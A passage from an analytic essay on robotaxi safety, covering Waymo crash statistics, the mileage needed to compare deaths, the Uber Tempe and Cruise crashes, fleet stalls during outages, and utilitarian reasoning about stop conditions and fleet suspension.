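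$$\frac{1.28}{4.06}\times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/64\,+\,1/901{,}525}}$$

where 64 and 901,525 are the numbers of crash involvements. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 64. If the human figure rested on only 10,000 crashes, the interval would hardly change.

The 64 crashes are too few to divide by type. IIHS counted three crashes with cyclists, which makes Waymo's rate 19% higher than the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's larger sample, nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected from human drivers.

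### Choices that change the answer

The threshold for counting a crash can reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues had 372 incidents with driverless Waymos on public roads before they judged severity. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate for police-reported crashes. Counting only the 25 that they were confident a person would report gives 0.5, 88% lower than the human rate. Their estimate of a 68% reduction includes the "maybe" cases, which is the cautious choice. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is right that data on self-driving crashes are much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human drivers.

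Reporting thresholds also vary between states. Arizona's police records include crashes with $300 of damage, while those in California and Texas start at $1,000. Arizona's lower threshold raises the recorded human crash rate in Phoenix and probably explains part of Waymo's large advantage there.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, these comparisons favour human drivers.

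The choice of area matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS gives them 1.27. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, and used police records as they were. Waymo added the unreported crashes and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and more dangerous. The two also disagree about Waymo's own cars, at 0.67 and 0.31 injury crashes per million miles, partly because IIHS left out people who complained of pain but walked away. The resulting reductions, 90% and 76%, are much closer than the rates behind them. (They also cover different years.)

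Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven little, but the remaining roads still differ in speed limit. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's, happened where the limit was above 45 mph. The researchers couldn't correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Fast roads probably make the human crashes more severe, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the taxis drive.

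The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. IIHS considers this a legitimate benchmark, but says that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". For an act utilitarian, the right benchmark is whoever would have driven the trip otherwise. Someone leaving a bar at midnight might have driven home drunk, while someone going to the airport would probably have taken an ordinary taxi, whose driver would almost certainly have been sober. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxis. Swiss Re and Waymo did compare them with recent models driven by people, which have better safety equipment, and the reduction in bodily injury claims fell only from 92% to 90%.

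A ride-hailing company with both self-driving and human-driven cars could answer this question with a randomised trial, in which the app chooses the car at random for passengers willing to take either. At the IIHS rates, ten million miles in each group would result in about 15 injury crashes with human drivers and three with self-driving cars. That is two million five-mile trips per group, which is a lot but not impossible.

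### Fault

Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was the main contributor to five of the 64 Waymo crashes, and possibly to another five. An act utilitarian also counts the other crashes if different driving would have avoided them, though a manufacturer might prefer to count only these ten.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference. In Waymo's own data, rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those involving human drivers. The driver behind is usually at fault, but a car that brakes less abruptly may prevent some of these injuries.

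Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault but leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison with human drivers consistent, but it excludes injuries that Waymo's cars cause without contact, such as when a sudden stop makes the driver behind swerve into a cyclist. If self-driving cars cause such crashes more often than people do, the published comparison can't show it.

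### Tesla and the other fleets

These results can't be transferred to another company's cars. IIHS also found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, ten involving other companies and 50 involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Nobody outside these companies can calculate their crash rates because they don't publish the necessary mileage.

Tesla isn't in the study because its taxi service in Austin began in 2025, with staff in the cars. Electrek put Tesla's unsupervised driving at 380,000 miles in late July 2026. Human drivers in Austin would average about 1.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, with about a 27% chance of having none. Even a crash-free record would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's taxis are safe. Engadget reports that Tesla's taxis had more accidents than human drivers during the Austin rollout, but doesn't say how it compared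 them.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Deaths are the most important outcome and the hardest to compare, because they are so rare. Suppose a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile and deaths happen independently. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05, \quad \text{so } \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

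Under the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs about 250 million death-free miles before its upper bound is as low as the human rate.

The human fatality rate has been falling, which raises the requirement. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.19 for 2024 and an estimate of 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that deaths fell another 2.5% in the first half of 2026, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the new rate as 1.02. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, has a higher estimate for the same six months in *Traffic Fatalities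 Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| NHTSA, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |
| NSC, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.12 | 268 million |
| IIHS, vehicles in fatal crashes, four cities, 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 136 million |

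The last row matches Waymo's driving most closely because it covers the same cities and leaves out freeways. It also counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which is how researchers count a fleet's crashes. The other rows count people killed on all American roads. Using the last row instead halves the distance needed.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the requirement for 2025 and well short of the one for 2026. But the rule of three only applies to miles without a death, and Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. It says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately. IIHS found no deaths in the first 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024. That puts the upper bound on the death rate at 6 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate in the last row. At that human rate, there would be no fatal crash in 50 million miles about a third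 of the time.

Against the 2025 rate, one death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 572 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate was a fifth of the human one could easily fail the test, because it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 273 million miles. A fleet that was only 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it was safer.

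The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same and that one death doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption fits software well. Waymo combines the miles from all its past software versions, but safe miles with an older version are weaker evidence about a new update. A bad update could also reach every car at once.

While deaths are too few to compare, serious injuries are a reasonable substitute because they are more common. Driverless cars might reduce deaths by even more, because they eliminate drunk driving and rarely speed. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these were all crashes that human drivers had, the simulations can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of a kind that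 humans don't.

### Extra traffic and lost bus trips

A lower crash rate reduces casualties only if the cars replace enough human driving. Leaving *E* aside, the fleet prevents casualties when

$$\frac{M_h}{M_s} > \frac{r_s}{r_h}.$$

Based on the IIHS figures, police-reportable crashes will rise unless at least 32% of a driverless taxi's miles replace human driving. The threshold for injury crashes is 18%, based on Waymo's figures.

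Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than human drivers', so its cars could drive more than five times the distance they replaced before injuries rose. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%. It therefore understates its case, as long as the extra traffic doesn't make other people crash more.

Waymos drive some of this distance empty. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the Waymo had passengers. Driving empty avoids injuries to occupants but transports no one, so casualties per passenger trip would be a fairer measure. Neither Waymo nor the government publishes the mileage needed to calculate it.

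When someone takes a self-driving taxi instead of a bus, the ride replaces no human driving, because the bus still runs. At Waymo's rate, five-mile rides of this kind add about one injury crash per 300,000 trips, which is a small risk for each passenger. The taxi also takes up more road space than a seat on a bus. If enough passengers switch, the bus company may run fewer buses, which harms the people who still depend on them.

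### Harms without a crash

Crash rates also don't measure delay. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The truck and bus regulator puts the average cost of an injury crash at $331,000, which may be too high for ordinary cars. At that figure, avoiding the crashes was worth $278 million, or about a dollar per mile driven. If a taxi stalls and delays 20 people for a minute, their lost time is worth about $7, which cancels the safety benefit of about seven miles of driving.

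Blocked ambulances matter much more. At the official value of a life, about 20 deaths from delayed ambulances would cancel the whole $278 million. There is no sign of anything close to that many, but crash databases aren't designed to record such deaths. If a heart attack patient reaches hospital four minutes late and dies there, the death will probably be attributed to the heart attack.

Dozens of test drivers for Waymo and Zoox were also injured in 2025, with sprains and whiplash from sudden stops and other mistakes, according to a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation described by Engadget and based on data from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. The true number may be higher because OSHA requires companies to report only some injuries. People inside Zoox said that drivers were still getting hurt in 2026. Driverless crash rates leave out these injuries because the cars had drivers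 in them and often hit nothing. Still, a hundred minor injuries would cost about $4.3 million at official values, or 1.5% of the estimated benefit. The larger worry is that the same sudden stops could injure passengers in driverless taxis, and those injuries would not count as crashes if the taxi hit nothing.

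## When should the car stop?

Sudden stops can injure people, as they injured the test drivers, so an act utilitarian compares the expected harm of stopping with that of driving on.

### Braking for something that may not be there

Suppose the sensors report an object in the road that might be a child or might be a plastic bag. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm of hitting it if it is, and *C* the expected harm of braking hard. If braking always prevents the collision, driving on has an expected harm of *pH* and braking has an expected harm of *C*. The car should brake when

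$$pH > C, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If hitting a child counts as 0.5 of a death and braking hard counts as 0.0005, the threshold for stopping is a 0.1% chance that the object is a child (0.0005 / 0.5). On the official injury weights, the braking figure equals a one-in-six chance of a minor injury, which is plausible with a van close behind. For objects exactly at the threshold, 999 of every 1,000 stops are false positives.

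This can still be the right policy. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 objects in a year, each with a 0.2% chance of being a child. If the cars brake for all of them, they make 9,980 needless stops, and the braking does as much harm as five deaths. If they never brake, they hit 20 children, which counts as ten deaths. A passenger would see only needless stops and might reasonably conclude that the software was broken.

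The threshold is a ratio, so an error in either estimate moves it by the same factor.

| Harm of braking | Harm of hitting | Threshold | Needless stops per real hazard, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 10% | 9 |

If braking is ten times as harmful as the engineers assumed, the car will wrongly stop for every object with a *p* between 0.1% and 1%. In the fleet example, the braking would then do as much harm as 50 deaths to prevent ten. Similarly, if the perception system reports a tenth of the true *p*, the car will behave as if the threshold were ten times higher.

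The harm of braking also changes from moment to moment. When nobody is behind the car, a hard stop may be no worse than a minute's delay for one passenger, which at the official values is about 1/38,000,000 of a death, so the threshold falls to about 1 in 19 million. No perception system can reliably distinguish a chance that small from one a hundred times larger, so on an empty road the car should brake for nearly anything it can't identify. It should brake gently if there is time, because gentle braking does less harm and the car can still brake hard later.

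Braking often reduces the speed of a crash without preventing it. If *H*<sub>b</sub> is the harm that remains after braking, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{H-H_b}.$$

If braking cuts the harm from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold is 0.25%. The car still has a strong reason to brake for a crash it can no longer avoid.

It might also wait for a better look. Suppose that another second of data would settle whether the object is a child, but that braking a second later would leave 0.4 of a death in expected harm if it is. Braking now costs *C*, and waiting costs *p*(*C* + 0.4), because the car brakes late only if the child is real. So waiting is better when

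$$p < \frac{C}{C+0.4} = \frac{0.0005}{0.4005},$$

which is about 1 in 800. Above that probability, the car should brake at once and accept that it will usually be wrong.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber's test cars waited a second before responding to a possible hazard, however likely it was. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel, but the software was driving. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, reconstructed what the software did.

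| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
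| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman who had been walking steadily for several seconds as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software treated her as travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

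So the estimate of *p* failed well before the car had to compare it with a threshold. With 2.5 seconds left, the car was about 48 metres from her and could have stopped with firm but not extreme braking of about 4 m/s². Even a 1% estimated chance that the object was a person crossing the road would have been ten times the threshold in the example. The constant reclassification was a reason to be unsure what the object was, but the planner received one classification at a time, with no sign that the previous one had been different.

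At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency. It then began what Uber called "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it delayed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed a needless stop, so we can't tell from them how harmful false alarms were.

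The pause made sense only if the operator would brake in time, because a late response from the software would then do little extra harm. Uber relied on her, and she was supposed to keep her hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake. But she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The software gave her no warning when the pause began and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

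After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The designers had in effect set *H* − *H*<sub>b</sub> to zero for every unavoidable crash, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

Uber also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph under this limit, and to between 20 and 25 mph under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards. Removing the pause without changing the limit would therefore have helped only a little.

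Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the system might have avoided fewer collisions in reality, but a simple system that did not have to plan a route would probably have saved her life.

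Uber later removed the pause, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so that result doesn't show that the pause had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

### Where a car should end up

Besides emergency braking for a hazard ahead, a car may have to stop because it can't continue safely, for example when a sensor fails or heavy snow begins. Engineers call the state it should then reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering body SAE International. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard describes only a "stable stopped" condition that is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk need not be the lowest available,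 and the standard excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway with its hazard lights on could meet this definition.

A self-driving system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. It normally covers the speed range, types of road, geographic area and weather. Uber's test cars in Tempe could drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, but not on highways, in heavy rain or on accumulated snow. The software enforced the geographic limit by warning the operator if a car was about to leave the mapped route, then gradually slowing the car if she didn't take over. Operators were responsible for noticing conditions such as the weather, an arrangement that wouldn't work in a car without an operator.

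The Tempe crash happened within all these limits, which allowed driving at night. Yet the software could not handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. The limits described where Uber wanted to test but left out this weakness, so the most important danger on the route could not have triggered a stop condition based on them.

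A single response to all failures inside the car is too crude. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had five levels of response, which appear in the investigation reports it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Carries on for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, with enough capability left | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
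| 3 | Something that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the failure, the less the car tries to reach a good stopping place. An act utilitarian can easily justify this. The side of the road is usually safer than the middle, but at level 5, driving there is probably more dangerous than stopping in the middle.

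### The Cruise crash

Cruise also programmed its cars to move to a safer place after some collisions. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She stopped in front of oncoming traffic, and a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds later.

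The car stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made the wheels turn at different speeds. The software classified the difference as a fault and stopped the car, still without detecting that anyone was there. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found two errors behind the second movement. The lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, towards the side of the car, so the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it had to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly,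 so the software calculated that the car still had some way to go.

The pullover was meant to get the car away from traffic, which usually reduces harm, but the benefit here was small. If a car stopped in its lane delays 30 people by ten minutes each, the total delay is 300 minutes. At the official values, a serious injury counts as much as about 4 million minutes of delay. If dragging someone adds one serious injury, pulling over does less expected harm than staying in the lane only when the chance that somebody is under the car is below about 1 in 13,000. The chance was far higher than that after the car hit something its own software had treated as a possible pedestrian. This calculation leaves out the risk that another vehicle hits the stationary car, which is low on a 25 mph street and much higher on a motorway.

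Waiting ten seconds for Cruise's remote staff to assess the crash would have been even better. The staff, in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them could see and hear that it had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. The wait would have delayed 30 people by ten seconds each, or five minutes in total, which is worth avoiding only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 800,000. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. He suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design, because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets.

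Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent says that it might not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman replies that it was physically possible. They both use a calculation in which the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the woman, just as she landed in its lane. The car sent the command to brake half a second later.

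Koopman's stronger criticism is about the seconds before that, when the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He argues that this conflicts with a California law requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. The prediction was correct except that it left out the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. Holding back would have delayed an empty car by a few seconds, so even a tiny chance of something unexpected was enough to justify it.

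### Hundreds of stopped cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's taxis stopped and stayed where they were. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that stopped mid-ride and stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

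The cars still worked during the power outage. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted after the power came back, explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the staff send the car advice rather than driving it, and that the car then usually proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. As the congestion worsened, Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

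The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. According to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, only 800 to 1,000 of the company's cars operate in the city. If so, the 1,500 figure is probably the number of stalls, with some cars stalling more than once. The same article says the outage also affected mobile networks, which might have lengthened the delays, although Waymo doesn't mention this.

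A similar event in China seems to have had a different cause. Late on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. Police blamed a "system failure", and the investigation was still open the next day. The Republic reports that a message on one passenger's screen said staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger got out alone. Police reported no injuries.

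The exact fault in Wuhan is less clear. A voice message in one car mentioned a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was more likely than many separate faults. If he was right, the cars could not pull over without a connection. That would be a serious design flaw, because a car most needs to stop safely by itself when it has lost contact.

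One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but the harm from many grows faster than their number, partly because they have to queue for help. Suppose that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute, so after ten minutes there are 200 cars in the queue and a new request takes five minutes to answer. The wait keeps growing until so many cars are stuck that few are still driving and able to send new requests.

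The other part is the road network. Suppose a street has two lanes in each direction, and each lane has a 5% chance of containing a stopped car. Traffic can normally get past in the other lane, and both lanes in a given direction are blocked only 0.25% of the time. If the number of stopped cars doubles, each lane has a 10% chance of being blocked, and both are blocked 1% of the time, which is four times as often. For an ambulance with a choice of two such streets, the chance that both streets are blocked rises sixteenfold. These figures assume that cars stop independently. In a blackout they stop at the same dark junctions, which makes blocked streets more likely, and people may need ambulances more than usual.

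If the total harm from *n* stopped cars is

$$D(n) = an^2,$$

then a single stopped car does harm *a*, but the hundredth adds *D*(100) − *D*(99) = 199*a*. A planner that uses the cost of an isolated stop will therefore underestimate the harm of stopping by a factor of about 200. Each Waymo that waited for confirmation may have been making a sensible choice by its own calculation, which didn't include the other cars waiting for the same staff.

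Waymo's remedy fits this analysis, because a car should need a higher probability of danger before it stops when stopping becomes more harmful. Waymo says it is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company hasn't said how much extra risk it accepts at those junctions, and a wrong setting could injure people. Koopman, quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis, thinks regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, when roads and buildings may be damaged too.

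### Inside or outside the utility function

Engineers can build a stop condition into a car in two ways. They can put it inside the utility function, as a penalty *K* for driving on when the condition applies:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\in A}\big(E[U\mid a]-K\,v(a)\big)$$

Here *v*(*a*) is 1 if action *a* violates the stop condition and 0 if it doesn't. Or they can put it outside, and let the planner choose only from the set *S* of actions that the condition permits:

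$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\in S}E[U\mid a]$$

A large enough estimated benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose a camera fails while the car is taking a sick passenger to hospital, and the penalty for driving on, *K*, is 0.001 of a death. The planner estimates that driving on will reduce the passenger's risk of death by 0.002 and add 0.0005 in crash risk. The net benefit of 0.0015 is more than the penalty, so the car drives on. But the planner made that estimate without the camera. If the true crash risk is 0.01, driving on adds five times as much risk as it removes.

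The engineers could raise *K* to cover this case, but they would have to know in advance how large the planner's errors could be. A stop condition is needed mostly when the car's own estimates have become unreliable. That is a good reason to put it outside the utility function, because inside the function, whether it applies would depend on those same estimates.

The car then no longer follows pure act utilitarianism. It will sometimes stop when it calculates that driving on would be better, and some of those calculations will be right. The developer can still be an act utilitarian if she expects the binding condition to reduce harm across the fleet, as she can with an absolute rule about solid lines.

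However, a rule outside the utility function can still be a bad rule. Uber's one-second pause and Cruise's pullover were both fixed responses that ran without comparing the harms at that moment. A planner that had weighed dragging a pedestrian against blocking traffic for a few minutes, even with a rough estimate of the chance that someone was underneath, would have stayed still. Binding rules fail when the information that triggers them is wrong, and the rest of the software then has less room to correct the mistake. Koopman suggests a better condition for the Cruise case. After a collision, the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath.

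A binding stop can also leave a car in a dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing. Engineers can avoid much of this danger by making only the decision to end the trip binding and letting the planner choose where to stop. *S* would then contain every trajectory that ends in a stop within, say, 30 seconds, and the car would choose the least harmful one. If the failure is too severe for the planner to do even that reliably, the car needs a simpler fallback, like the quick stop at Cruise's level 5.

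### Orders from police and firefighters

Eight minutes after the Cruise crash, emergency responders were at the scene. Through the car, they asked the remote staff not to move it until they had freed the woman trapped underneath. The software still had no record of anyone under the car. If it had weighed the request against the delay to traffic, using its own estimate of the danger, it could have decided to move the car.

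An act utilitarian might answer that a well-designed planner would treat the order as evidence. Firefighters rarely tell a car to stay put without a reason, so the order should sharply raise the estimated chance of a hidden danger, and the car would then obey without a binding rule. This works if the planner can estimate the probability of dangers it can't identify, such as a gas leak round the corner or a hose under the back wheels, but few engineers would want to rely on that. A binding rule gives the same result in nearly all these cases, and firefighters can depend on it when they crawl under a car.

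The rule also has to cover false orders, because anyone can buy a reflective vest. If a false order to stay delays ten people by five minutes each, 50 minutes in total, and ignoring a genuine one adds 0.01 of a death in expected harm, staying is better as long as the order has more than about a 1 in 7,500 chance of being genuine. So the car should stay even if the person is probably a prankster. But this calculation treats each order separately, and there would be many more pranksters if they learned that it always worked. A robber could also use the rule to trap a passenger. The car should therefore obey first and have remote staff check the order straight away.

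Orders to move need more caution. A police officer may wave a car through a red light or onto the pavement to let an ambulance past, and the patient could die if the car refuses. But if the order is false, or the car has misread a gesture meant for someone else, the car may drive into people. The software should therefore keep checking for people in the car's path, and no order should override that check. At the Cruise crash, if an officer who hadn't seen the woman had ordered the car to clear the lane, it would have been wrong for the car to obey.

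Remote staff can settle many of these conflicts, since they can talk to the officer and look through the car's cameras. But as the blackout showed, they may be hardest to reach when hundreds of cars need them at once. Each stop condition therefore needs a default for when nobody answers. A car that has been told to stay should stay there, while a car at a dark traffic light should treat the intersection as a four-way stop.

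## When should a whole fleet be stopped?

If the driving software may be faulty, a company or a regulator has to decide whether any of the cars that run it should keep driving. They should compare suspending the fleet with the alternatives, as they would when releasing its software, because the passengers will still want to travel and many will go in cars with human drivers. The fleet should stop if its continued driving has a higher expected harm than the driving that would replace it, after allowing for what they would learn from a pause.

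Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and causes 0.02 serious injuries per million miles, compared with 0.2 for human drivers. A regulator suspects a fault that would raise the fleet's rate to 0.4, and is considering a three-month suspension. These are the serious injuries to expect over the 30 million miles:

| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.6 | 12 |
| Suspend | 6 | 6 |

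A needless suspension costs 5.4 injuries, while continuing with the fault costs 6. If *q* is the probability that the fault is real, suspension is better when

$$6q > 5.4(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{5.4}{11.4} \approx 0.47.$$

So the regulator should suspend the fleet if the fault is more than about 47% likely. The length of the suspension and the number of miles cancel out, which leaves only the three rates:

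$$q > \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_f - r_s}$$

Here *r*<sub>*h*</sub> is the human rate, *r*<sub>*s*</sub> the fleet's normal rate and *r*<sub>*f*</sub> its rate with the fault.

| Fleet's normal rate | Rate with the fault | Suspend if the fault is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | Never |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 20% |

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers should stop on weaker evidence, because less is lost if the suspicion is wrong. The replacement matters too. If half the passengers took an existing bus or stayed at home, human driving would cause three injuries instead of six, and the first fleet's threshold would fall from 47% to 21%. (The lost trips would then count as a cost of suspension.)

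### Shorter pauses and partial bans

The regulator might learn something from a pause. Suppose a one-month pause would force the company to find and fix a fault that would otherwise last all three months. If the fault is real, the pause reduces injuries from 12 to 2.4, preventing 9.6. If it isn't, the pause leads to 1.8 more injuries. Pausing therefore reduces expected injuries if the probability that the fault is real is above 1.8 / (9.6 + 1.8), or about 16%.

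This only works if the company needs the pause to find the fault. If its engineers would find it just as quickly from driving records and simulations while the cars kept running, the threshold goes back to 47%. A fleet that keeps driving also produces evidence, although people may get hurt.

Keeping the fleet off one type of road can change the answer even more. If the fault appears only on roads that make up a tenth of the fleet's miles, avoiding those roads adds about 0.5 injuries if the suspicion is wrong and prevents about 11 if it is right. The company should avoid them if the fault is more than 4.7% likely. Suspending driving on all other roads as well would add another 4.9 injuries and prevent none. But the company has to know where the fault appears, and a fault in predicting pedestrians may appear on every road.

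### Is it right to start early?

The same comparison applies before a fleet is on the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND modelled future road deaths under a policy that allows self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early deployment saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

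These results depend on how fast the cars improve and how many people adopt them. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017) treats both as deeply uncertain, and an accompanying tool lets users enter their own assumptions. Kalra and Groves also argue that the cars improve faster if they drive on public roads. Kalra compares the cars with new human drivers, who are allowed on the road with fairly little skill because they need the practice.

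One objection is that early crashes may destroy trust. Groves raises it himself in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, warning that the technology could be shelved for 20 years if the public isn't ready for deaths.

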